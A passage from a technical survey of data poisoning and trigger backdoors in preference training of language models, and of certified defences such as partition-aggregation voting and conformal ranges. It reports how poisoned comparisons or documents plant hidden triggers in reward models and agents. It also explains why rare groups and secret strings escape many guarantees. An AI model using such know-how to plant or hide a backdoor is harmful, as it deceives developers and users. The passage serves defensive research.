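No published experiment appears to have tested a trigger backdoor against a preference-learning method that is provably robust to adversarial corruption. Yang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues flipped labels in their experiments but did not use a trigger. *TPO* (2026) compares several robust variants of DPO with 10% to 40% of the training labels flipped, but reports their average accuracy on clean test data.

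Fu and colleagues came closest to such a test in a comparison that included rDPO, a version of DPO with a proof of robustness to random labelling errors. They poisoned preference data so that a trigger would make Llama-2-7b less helpful or less harmless.

| Training method | Triggered loss of helpfulness | Triggered loss of harmlessness | Average stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 93.5 |
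| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 95.1 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 88.4 |

rDPO did no better than ordinary DPO on helpfulness and slightly better on harmlessness. IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, lost the least on triggered prompts, but its behaviour on clean prompts changed the most. These results don't contradict the rDPO theorem, because it assumes random errors spread across all kinds of prompts, and the attacker's errors all fall on triggered ones. They do show that describing a method as "provably robust" is no evidence that it protects against a trigger.

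*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) runs a trigger attack that poisons about 10% of the preference data, but its defences certify generated text instead of bounding average reward.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would take a method with a guarantee at ε = 1%, plant a trigger using at most 1% of the comparisons, and train four models, using the robust method and an ordinary one, each with and without the poison. Methods that need fixed features could choose among existing answers, as in the main experiments of Yang and colleagues. If the robust method blocked the trigger, that would be useful evidence about the algorithm, even though its theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

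### What an evaluator should report

A useful report needs at least the clean score, the triggered score, the share and number of poisoned examples, and the trigger probability. The experiments above suggest a few more entries. The table shows the completed template for two of those experiments.

| Entry | Rando and Tramèr, 7B reward model | Hu and colleagues, 4B agent, rare string |
|---|---|---|
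| Data the attacker could change | Prompts and labels of comparisons | Pretraining documents |
| Poison share and count | 0.5%, 212 comparisons | 0.0005%, 2,500 documents |
| Training stage tested | Reward model, before PPO | Finished agent |
| Clean score (unpoisoned model) | 74.5% correct (73.1%) | Command on 0% of prompts (0%) |
| Triggered score (unpoisoned model) | 42.5% correct (73.3%) | Command on 1.4% of prompts (0%) |
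| Size of test | About 2,200 comparisons | About 1,000 prompts, 32 attempts each |
| Trigger probability, p | Not reported, presumably near 0 | Near 0 |

The unpoisoned model's scores serve as a control, because a trigger can confuse a model that has no backdoor. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, adding the secret word raised the unpoisoned model's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the poisoned model's by 32.0, so the poison accounts for a difference of 32.2 points.

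Evaluators need both the share and the number of poisoned examples. The share can be compared with a theorem's ε, and the number better indicates the attacker's effort if the dataset later grows. Repeating the experiment with several shares and triggers also helps, since a single failed attack may only mean that the evaluator chose a weak trigger or used too little poison.

The evaluator should estimate p from untouched data, say which population p describes, and give the average score at several values of q, the share of deployment prompts that contain the trigger. For the poisoned reward model, this average is 74.5% at q = 0.01%, 58.5% at q = 50%, and 42.5% at q = 100%, which is the case for someone who puts the secret word in every prompt.

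## Guaranteeing behaviour within a rare group of inputs

An evaluator who knows the trigger can test triggered prompts separately. A developer would prefer a training method that guarantees good behaviour on those prompts in advance, called a conditional guarantee. Whether such a guarantee is possible depends on the size of the group of triggered inputs relative to the adversary's budget.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

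We can imagine two worlds that are identical except that pancakes are the worse choice with quinces in the first and the better choice in the second. Quince comparisons make up a share p of the training data, and we assume for now that honest labellers never make mistakes.

Every honest quince label goes against pancakes in the first world and favours them in the second. In either world, the adversary reverses half of the quince labels. The developer therefore receives evenly split quince labels in both cases, and no training method can distinguish the two worlds from the data. If the method recommends pancakes with probability t, it is wrong with probability t in the first world and 1 − t in the second, so in at least one world it is wrong with probability at least 50%.

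The attack changes a share p/2 of the data, so the adversary can carry it out whenever p/2 ≤ ε. At ε = 1%, no method can protect a group that makes up 2% of the data or less.

Honest disagreement makes the attack cheaper. If 75% of honest labels favour the better answer, reversing a quarter of the group's labels is enough to split them evenly, so the condition becomes p/4 ≤ ε and the limit rises to 4%. In general, if a share a of honest labels favour the better answer, the adversary needs

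p(a − ½) ≤ ε.

The table gives the limit for several levels of agreement, with the reward difference that would produce each one under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Honest labels that favour the better answer | Reward difference | Share of the group's labels to reverse | Largest unprotected group at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unlimited | 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 25% | 4% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 23% | 4.3% |
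| 62% | 0.5 | 12% | 8% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 5% | 20% |

Small differences in reward are easier to hide, but a wrong choice then loses less reward. For small differences, a exceeds one half by about a quarter of the reward difference. The adversary can therefore hide a difference of about 4ε/p, and a learner that can only guess loses half of that, 2ε/p, in at least one of the worlds. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, this is a loss of 0.2. Dividing an average-case bound B by p gave a limit of the same form, B/p, so when B is proportional to ε, no method can improve on that limit by more than a constant factor.

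Quinces are far below the limit. Only about ten honest comparisons mention them, and the adversary could split those evenly by reversing two or three. With a budget of 1,000, the adversary could even make the quince data look like honest data from the opposite world. A method that learns properly from honest data would then be wrong most of the time, rather than half the time.

The argument assumes that nothing else in the data distinguishes the two worlds. If the model class ties quinces to apples and pears, leaving no spare memorization capacity for a separate quince rule, the honest fruit comparisons can distinguish them. The linear theorem of Mandal and colleagues relies on restrictions of this kind, and it still requires a quince feature to be active in 5% of the data. In the table, the limit for a reward difference of 1 is 4.3%, so the theorem's requirement is close to the minimum for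 any method.

### When clean data never contain the trigger

If p = 0, the adversary has no clean labels to reverse. A secret string could change the right answer or make no difference to it. The clean data would be the same in either case, so the developer can't tell which is true, even if ε = 0.

A developer can settle this only by assuming that the string should not change the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a meaningless string of letters, but it would be wrong for "I'm allergic to eggs", which should change the assistant's suggestions even if it never appears in the training data. So the developer can't simply require the assistant to ignore every phrase missing from the clean data.

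### Poisoning a whole subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on natural groups such as the quince prompts. The attacker wants the model to fail on the whole group and doesn't need to alter any input after training.

Their impossibility theorem divides the data into k non-overlapping groups. The attacker finds the group with the fewest examples and adds a copy of each example in it with the label reversed. This takes at most n/k additions, because the smallest of k groups can't contain more than n/k of the n examples. The learner then keeps its original answer for that group with probability below one half. If the smallest group has a share p of the underlying distribution, fewer than 2pn additions are enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−pn/2). For quinces, pn is 10, so the attacker needs fewer than 20 forged comparisons,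 with probability at least 99.3%.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to any chosen group and to an attacker who can only flip labels. Flipping more than half of the group's labels forces the learner to adopt the wrong label for that group.

Both theorems apply only to locally dependent learners, whose predictions for a group depend only on that group's labels. Nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models with many parameters behave this way, and Jagielski and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks may do so too. The two-world argument doesn't require local dependence, because it uses worlds in which the other groups' data don't help. A learner that treats quinces like apples would resist the attack in a world where quinces are like apples, but even without an attack it would be wrong about them in a world where they aren't.

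In experiments, some learners were more robust than the theorem would suggest. Even when poisoned points outnumbered a group's own examples by two to one, no group's accuracy fell to zero. But a small number of poisoned points could still do serious damage. On CIFAR-10, 126 of them produced a 74% error rate in one group and barely changed accuracy elsewhere.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested trimming. On a face-recognition dataset, it eliminated the damage to the worst-hit group, where accuracy had fallen by 48 percentage points, but slightly increased the damage to another group, from 24 points to 26. In a small synthetic example, the attacker adds 30 poisoned points to a group of 20 honest ones, and trimming removes honest points instead of the poison. The same could happen with the forged quince comparisons.

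Another defence, activation clustering, looks for unusual clusters in a network's internal representations. In one test it found every poisoned point, but it removed 26% of the training set in total, including so much clean data that the damage only fell from 22 points to 19.

### Small groups and fairness

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses two indistinguishable worlds to study how poisoning affects fairness between groups. Its adversary is weaker than the one in the argument above because the examples it can corrupt are chosen at random, much as in Huber's model. The adversary therefore has to outweigh honest examples with forged ones. With noiseless labels, this adversary can produce an even split only in groups of size up to ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% here instead of 2%.

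They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the smaller group makes up a share P of the population, then for some sets of classifiers the adversary can add at least

ε / (2P(1 − P)(1 − ε)), up to a maximum of 1,

to this difference, with probability at least one half and however much data the learner has. At ε = 1%, this is 0.06 for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 0.51 for a group of 1%. For a group of 0.5% it reaches the maximum, so one group could receive every favourable decision and the other none.

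In a second theorem, which is closer to the problem of backdoors, the adversary can make the learner return a classifier that has the best possible accuracy but is still unfair by at least ε/(2P), again capped at 1. For a group of 1%, this unfairness is 0.5, and testing accuracy alone would not reveal it. Konstantinov and Lampert also give learning methods that match their lower bounds up to constant factors when data are plentiful, so the dependence on ε/P is not a weakness of the proof.

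These results concern the difference in error between groups, not the error within any one group, so an assistant that answered every prompt equally badly would count as perfectly fair.

### An adversary who knows the test input

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the test input before choosing which training examples to corrupt. The standard guarantees against this attack still bound an average over inputs, although they sound like per-input guarantees.

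*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that the outcome depends on how the poisoning budget grows with the dataset. If the budget grows more slowly than the dataset, any class of classifiers that is learnable from clean data remains learnable under attack. For example, a budget that grows as the square root of the dataset size allows 316 poisoned examples out of 100,000 and 3,162 out of 10 million. An attacker who always contributes 250 examples also meets this condition.

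If the budget is instead a constant share of the data, however small, an adversary can raise some learners' error close to 100%. In the proof, natural inputs lie on two parallel circles, one for each label, and a plane between the circles separates them. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the mirror-image arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the poisoned data perfectly but puts the target on the wrong side.

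*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) appears to contradict this. It proves that with noiseless labels, the best achievable error is proportional to Vε, where V is the VC dimension. When V and ε are small, that error is far below 100%.

The results are compatible because they concern different learners. The negative theorem of Gao and colleagues covers learners whose error vanishes as they receive more clean data. Such a learner must adopt the tilted plane, because the same data could be clean data from a world in which the tilted plane is correct. The method of Hanneke and colleagues divides the data into many small parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. At ε = 1%, each part contains only about 14 examples, too few to reveal a short arc. The tradeoff is that the method's error need not vanish, even on clean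 data.

This tradeoff is a problem for anyone who wants both robustness and specialised knowledge. A learner that picks up every rare exception, given enough data, will also pick up planted ones, but ignoring every pattern small enough for an adversary to forge means missing some genuine exceptions. Experimental results are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and Gupta and colleagues found across 1,626 poisoning experiments that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks on subpopulations.

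Preference labels are noisy, which makes the problem worse. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that with noisy labels the best achievable excess error is about √(Vε), ignoring logarithmic factors. With V = 10, ε = 1% and constants of 1, this is 32%, compared with 10% for noiseless labels.

The proof starts with a learner that sees many tosses of a coin and has to predict one more. The adversary knows how that toss landed and can alter 1% of the others. To do well on honest data, the learner's prediction must shift from mostly tails to mostly heads as the observed share of heads rises from about 40% to 60%. If the probability of predicting heads rose from 0 to 100% over that range, it would increase by 5 percentage points for each extra point of heads. The adversary can move the observed share by one point in either direction, so the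 prediction can differ by about 10 percentage points depending on which outcome the adversary wants to hide. This difference is √ε, with ε = 0.01. With V coins, the adversary makes all its changes to tosses of the coin being predicted, so ε becomes Vε.

The learner also has to randomise, because a deterministic rule switches from tails to heads at a single threshold. If the coin's bias lies near that threshold, the adversary can make the rule wrong almost every time.

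In all three papers, the test input is drawn at random from the natural distribution before the adversary sees it. The error is the share of natural inputs on which the adversary would succeed. Quince prompts make up much less than 10% of natural inputs, so they could all be vulnerable even if the error is only 10%. Prompts that contain a secret string aren't included in the average at all. Some of these methods can also certify individual predictions, which is a different kind of guarantee.

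### Learning for a list of named groups

With honest data, a learner can do well on many groups at once. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set out the goal. The developer supplies a class of predictors and a list of groups, which may overlap. The learner must produce one predictor such that, for every group g on the list,

error within g ≤ the lowest error within g of any predictor in the class + a small allowance.

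The best predictor may differ from group to group. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out that there may be no single predictor in the class that does well on every group, so the learner may have to combine several. For suitable loss functions, the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles the logarithmic factor.

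The guarantee compares predictors by their error on the distribution that produced the training data. If an attacker has filled the quince group with forged examples, the predictor with the lowest error in that group recommends pancakes. Adding "prompts that mention quinces" to the list of groups would then make the learner follow the forged labels more closely.

The same problem affects group-robust training for language models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives an objective that combines average performance with that of the worst group:

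(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' DPO losses) + χ · (the largest group's DPO loss),

where "largest" refers to the loss and not to the group's size. At χ = 0 this is ordinary DPO with weighted groups, and at χ = 1 only the worst group counts. The paper introduces the mixture because concentrating on the worst group can harm average performance.

Suppose the quince group contains 1,000 forged comparisons and about ten honest ones, and the policy currently has the right preferences, rating pancakes 1 below the better answer. It gives each forged label a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. A policy with the right preferences has an average loss of at most about 0.69 on honest groups, so the quince group has the highest loss. With χ = 1, training works only on reducing that group's loss until it is no higher than another group's, even though the forgeries make up just 1% of the data.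 To reduce the loss to 0.69, the policy must become at least indifferent between pancakes and the better answer.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a possible conflict of this kind between group robustness methods and poisoning defences. Naming a group helps only if the developer has trustworthy data about it.

### Reliable ranges for named groups

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and attach a reliable warning to its answers. With each answer, the cooking assistant could give a range for the rating a person would award it, set so that the true rating falls inside the range 95% of the time. This is hard to guarantee within each group as well as overall.

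Barber and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method that must cover every group above a minimum size can do essentially no better than to lower its overall failure rate in proportion to the size of the smallest group. To fail at most 5% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, it needs prediction ranges about as wide as those that fail 0.5% of the time overall. If the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the population, the overall failure rate would have to be 0.0005%. The standard method sets its ranges by ranking past errors, and at that failure rate it would need about 200,000 held-out examples to produce finite ranges.

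Restricting the collection of groups makes the problem easier, but not for very rare ones. Barber and colleagues get nearly optimal ranges if the collection's VC dimension is well below

mn / (ln n)²,

where m is the smallest group's share and n is the number of held-out examples. With n = 100,000 and a constant of 1, this is about 75 for groups of 10%. For groups of 0.01% it is less than 0.1, so no useful collection qualifies.

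A short list of groups is more manageable. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that covers every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Coverage within each group is at least 95%, and exceeds 95% by no more than

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share).

With 20 groups and 100,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of inputs. For quinces the formula gives 200 points, which places no limit on the excess. The ranges for quince prompts are still valid, but they could be far too wide to be useful. A randomised version achieves exactly 95% in every group, though this doesn't ensure narrow ranges.

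The guarantee also holds when the mix of prompts changes, provided the change only reweights groups on the list. If "mentions quinces" is on the list, coverage is still 95% for someone who puts "quince" in every prompt (q = 100%).

The ranges can have correct coverage even when the assistant behaves badly. If the assistant is backdoored, a correct range would show users that quince answers are likely to get poor ratings, but the assistant would still recommend pancakes. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the data used to set the ranges come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so the developer has to keep those data out of the attacker's reach.

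### How many trusted samples a group needs

Trusted data, meaning honest labels from a source the attacker can't touch, distinguish the two worlds even though the poisoned data look the same in both. If every quince prompt had the same right answer and labellers never made mistakes, one trusted label would be enough. With 75% agreement, the majority of nine labels would be right about 95% of the time.

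Jagielski and colleagues similarly suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack on a subpopulation. They note that their impossibility theorem applies only to defences without human input.

Real groups contain many different prompts, so the developer needs to sample them. Suppose the assistant answers n randomly chosen quince prompts, and a trusted reviewer marks each answer as acceptable or not. If the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. A developer who tests 59 prompts and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate in the group is below 5%. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 90 prompts with no failures.

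Insisting on no failures would also reject many good models. Allowing a few takes more samples but makes the test fairer.

| Failures allowed | Trusted samples needed to show error below 5% | Chance that a model with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

These numbers don't depend on how rare the group is, but the effort of finding the samples does. Collecting 59 natural quince prompts would mean searching through about 590,000 prompts. Asking people to write them is easier, but the 5% limit then applies to the kind of quince prompts those people write. The reviewers also need to be more reliable than ordinary labellers, because if they preferred the worse answer 27% of the time, even a perfect assistant would appear to fail often.

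Testing the model on a separate trusted sample takes far fewer trusted labels than adding them to the training data. If honest labellers prefer pancakes 27% of the time, the developer would have to add about 2,200 trusted labels to the training data to outvote the attacker's 1,000 forged ones. A separate test needs only 59 to expose the problem. The developer can then discard the untrusted quince comparisons, train again, and test the result on a fresh sample.

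Testing many groups requires only slightly more samples from each. To have 95% confidence in 1,000 groups at once, with no failures allowed, the developer needs 194 samples from each group. The total is 194,000 samples if the groups don't overlap, and fewer if one prompt can count towards several groups.

### The groups must be named in advance

Every method that works for rare groups requires a list of those groups. Jagielski and colleagues make the same point about validation data, which help only if the defender knows which subpopulations might be attacked. A developer can list ingredients, languages, professions and political topics and collect trusted samples for each, but an attacker who knows or guesses the list can choose a trigger that isn't on it.

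Listing every possible trigger doesn't work either. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters. The number of samples needed per string grows only logarithmically with the number of strings, so each string would need just 1,329 samples, but the developer would have to test every string. The logarithm in multi-group learning also doesn't help, because almost none of these strings would appear in the training data.

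A broader group, such as "prompts that contain a meaningless 20-letter string", would include prompts with the attacker's trigger. The developer could test 59 such prompts with random strings and find no failures. This would be good evidence that the assistant handles meaningless strings well on average, but the chance that one of the 59 contained the attacker's string would be about 3 in 10²⁷.

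## Certifying single predictions against poisoned data

A developer who can't list every possible trigger can instead check each prompt when somebody submits it. With some training methods, the developer can calculate how many training examples an attacker could change without altering the answer to that prompt. This number is the answer's certified radius.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

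Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a simple way to get such certificates. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training data into disjoint shards, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example it is placing.
2. Train one model on each shard, with a fixed random seed, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model.
3. Give the submitted prompt to every model and count the answers as votes.
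4. Return the most common answer. If it leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, certify it against k changes.

Adding or removing one example alters one shard, so it can change at most one model's vote. A model that switches from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. After k changes, a lead of 2k + 1 is still at least 1, so the prediction stays the same.

Suppose the cooking assistant consists of 20 such models, and a user asks what to serve with roast chicken and quinces. Sixteen models output "potatoes" and four output "pancakes". The lead of 12 is enough for k = 5, which requires 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. If an attacker switched five models from potatoes to pancakes, potatoes would still win 11 to 9, but switching a sixth would produce a tie.

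The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this argument. If the attacker had made up to five changes before training, undoing them couldn't change the answer either, so clean data would also have produced potatoes.

Certifying a prediction against 1,000 poisoned comparisons requires a lead of 2,001 votes. The lead can't exceed the number of models, so the developer needs at least 2,001 shards of about 50 comparisons each, and with that minimum all the models must agree. If a tenth of the models preferred the same other answer, the developer would need 2,502 shards of about 40 comparisons each.

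These figures are for an attacker who adds comparisons. Levine and Feizi count a replacement as two changes, since removing the old example can alter one shard and inserting the new one can alter another. Certifying 1,000 replacements could therefore take 4,001 shards of about 25 comparisons each. The doubling disappears if the attacker can change only labels and the sharding rule does not depend on them. It should also disappear if the developer assigns shards by a serial number fixed before the attacker had access to the data.

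An attack that has already happened also reduces the lead. With 2,001 models and 1,000 added forgeries in separate shards, the vote on a quince prompt could be 1,001 to 1,000. Potatoes would still win, as the theorem guarantees, but the certified radius calculated from the poisoned data would be zero.

### Why rarity gives the attacker no discount

This calculation doesn't depend on the trigger probability p or the deployment trigger share q, because the developer counts the votes on the specific prompt that somebody submitted. An attacker who adds 1,000 comparisons can change at most 1,000 votes on that prompt, whether prompts like it make up a tenth of all traffic or have never occurred before. The same limit applies whether the trigger is a secret string or the word "quince".

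Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the certificate protects against a trigger only if the trigger does not already work on models trained on clean data. The certificate compares the answers that clean training and poisoned training produce for the same triggered prompt. If a strange string causes errors even in clean models, the certified answer may be wrong.

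A vote certificate guarantees only that an answer stays unchanged, not that it is correct, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that no training method can protect correct answers for a very rare group. The vote resists forged quince data because it gives so little weight to any quince data. The ten or so honest quince comparisons sit in at most ten shards, so even if pancakes really were the best thing to serve with quinces, ten models that had learned this couldn't outvote 1,991 that hadn't.

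### What small shards cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10. The table's last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with half of the test images still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
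| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A useful model can be trained on 50 images of digits but not on 50 photographs. On CIFAR10, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 made the certificates smaller because the models disagreed more. Whether 50 comparisons are enough for a cooking assistant would depend mostly on what the starting language model had already learned about food.

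Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many shards a developer can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. If a cooking model needs 5,000 comparisons, a dataset of 100,000 can be split into 20 shards, and the certified radius is at most nine, or 0.009% of the data. More data helps a great deal if the number of forgeries stays fixed. Certifying 250 additions takes 501 shards, which gives each model about 200 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 but about 20,000 in one of 10 million.

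Training so many models needn't take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by the square root of the number of shards. On 1.28 million small images from 1,000 classes, they trained 16 narrow networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But making predictions with the 16 networks took about six to eight times as long as with the wide one, and accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%.

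Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and each shard's model needs as little training data as possible.

### Counting how many flips each model withstands

The vote certificate makes the worst-case assumption that a single change to any model's shard is enough to change its vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a calculation for attackers who only flip labels. They compute how many flips it would take to change each model's vote, then find the combination of models that changes the result with the fewest total flips.

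If 11 models all agree, an attacker has to change the predictions of six of them, so the ordinary certificate covers five flips. If changing any one model's prediction takes 20 flips, the attacker needs 120, and the certified radius rises to 119.

Counting the flips for an ordinary neural network is hard, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use networks wide enough to behave like kernel methods, a simpler kind of model. In the simplest case, with two classes and strong regularisation, the network's score is a sum over training examples. Each example contributes its label, +1 or −1, multiplied by its similarity to the test input. The attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the labels that contribute most to the current answer, and the number of flips needed to change the sign of the sum gives the exact radius.

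On CIFAR10, an ensemble with ten shards withstood 219 label flips in the median case, and one with 1,000 shards withstood 173. The gap was wider on MNIST, at 356 flips for 12 shards and 82 for 1,200. These models were strongly regularised; with weak regularisation, more shards helped. A single network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR10 images still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether splitting the data improves robustness when the underlying model is already robust.

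The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the experiments used image features that the attacker was assumed unable to affect. The certificates also have limited relevance to trigger backdoors because they don't cover an attacker who adds new comparisons.

### Two certificates for one policy

Research on offline reinforcement learning has separate definitions for average-case and per-input guarantees against poisoning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, divide recorded trajectories into shards, train a policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. They certify two properties:

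- *Per-state action stability* means that in a given situation, the policy chooses the same action after any poisoning within the budget.
- A *cumulative reward bound* means that after any such poisoning, the policy's total reward stays above a stated level.

Their example of a critical situation is a car that has to brake for a pedestrian. A driving policy could satisfy a demanding reward bound and still fail to brake at one rare kind of crossing. An action certificate for that crossing rules out this failure if the policy brakes there when trained on clean data.

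The vote margin at a critical moment may be small, so one version of COPA adds up the votes from several recent moments. This helps when the right action rarely changes between moments, but it could hurt if the pedestrian has only just appeared.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the two types action-level and policy-level robustness. Their policy-level certificate bounds expected reward over the randomness of both the training and the environment, whereas COPA bounds the reward of particular episodes in a deterministic environment. They don't use shards. Instead they add random noise during training, using methods from differential privacy, a field that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. If changing r examples can multiply the probability of any training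 outcome by at most e^c, then, apart from a small correction,

expected reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) × expected reward before poisoning.

At c = 0.1, poisoning can reduce the expected reward by at most about 10%. A backdoor with a rare trigger could stay well within that limit. For an action-level certificate, Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy policies and estimate how often each action is the top choice. They certify an action if it would remain the most frequent even after the probabilities shifted as far as the noise allows.

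The experiments used two Atari games. The table compares the method with COPA, which also certifies against changes to whole trajectories, at the noise levels where the two methods earned similar rewards.

| Game | Method | Average reward | Mean action-level radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Liu and colleagues | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | Liu and colleagues | 320.8 | 7.6 |
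| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Liu and colleagues describe their radii as about five times larger, but this refers to the largest radius over all situations. The mean radius is larger by a similar factor in Freeway but only slightly larger in Breakout. Without noise, the policy earned a reward of 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, so the protection reduced the reward by about a sixth in each game.

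Their policy-level result looks more dramatic, but the comparison of percentages with COPA is hard to interpret. In Freeway, they could certify a loss of less than 50% with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, whereas the figure for COPA was 0.008%. Their Freeway dataset has only 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the COPA figure must come from a much larger dataset. COPA also had to search every sequence of actions a poisoned policy might take, so it could certify only the first 400 of an episode's 2,000 steps.

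Neither table column covers triggered situations. The mean radius of 58.7 is taken over situations that came up in normal play, and the radius in a rare situation could be zero.

### Certifying generated text

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each choice affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt the vote to text generation. The models vote on one token at a time, and each winning token is added to every model's input before the next vote. The certified radius of a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it. With fewer changes to the training data than that, the first token can't change, so the models vote on the second token after the same text as before. The second token therefore can't change either, and the same reasoning applies to every later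 token.

They call an answer *stable* if poisoning within the budget can't change any of its tokens, and *valid* if such poisoning can't turn it into a particular harmful output. Stability is often more than a user needs. It doesn't matter whether the cooking assistant begins with "You could" or "Try", and a developer may care only that it doesn't recommend pancakes.

The certificate for validity depends on the fewest votes an attacker must switch to make one target win. Suppose 20 models give eight votes to potatoes, seven to rice, five to carrots and none to pancakes. The lead is one, so a single change might replace potatoes with rice, and the stability certificate is zero. To make pancakes win with the fewest switches, the attacker takes votes from potatoes until they are level with rice, then from both until they are level with carrots, and then from all three. Five switches produce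 a four-way tie, and pancakes need a sixth to win outright.

The paper's general formula appears to omit a subtraction. It counts all the votes the target needs to overtake its rivals, including any it had at the start. In the earlier vote of 16 for potatoes and four for pancakes, it gives 10, although an attacker has to turn only seven models for pancakes to win. The omission makes no difference when no model initially favours the target. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity figures below are too high.

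In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. The median certified radius was 249, about 0.5% of the data. The maximum possible with 500 votes is 249 or 250, depending on how ties are resolved, so at least half of the test prompts produced a nearly unanimous vote. The radius is measured in additions and removals, so if a replacement affects two shards, the certificate covers only about 124 replacements.

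The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one at a time on a single GPU increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough GPUs could bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers made the single-GPU version about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius fell to 163.

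Preference training gave much weaker certificates. Ghitu and Wicker used DPO to train 20 copies of each of three small models on separate shards of human comparisons. With 20 models, the certificate can't extend much beyond nine changes. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which they could certify the answer's first token against nine changes.

| Model | Stability | Stability with a run-off | Validity | Validity, collective |
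|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

In a run-off, the models vote a second time between the two leading tokens. The collective figures come from certifying batches of 100 prompts together. An attacker who can make nine changes may be able to alter any one answer in a batch but not many at once, so most of the answers must stay the same.

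The headline result, over 90% validity at nine changes, is for collective certificates. It is the wrong number to use for trigger backdoors, because a guarantee that at least 99 answers out of 100 survive is an average over the batch, and the attacker chooses which one fails. Ghitu and Wicker intend collective certificates for conversations in which an attack has to succeed several times. An attacker who needs only one bad answer to one triggered prompt doesn't have to spread the budget of changes across several answers.

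A certificate is also valid only for a harmful output named in advance. Certifying against "serve pancakes" doesn't rule out "serve crêpes", just as testing quince prompts doesn't cover other triggers.

### Attacks beyond the certified budget

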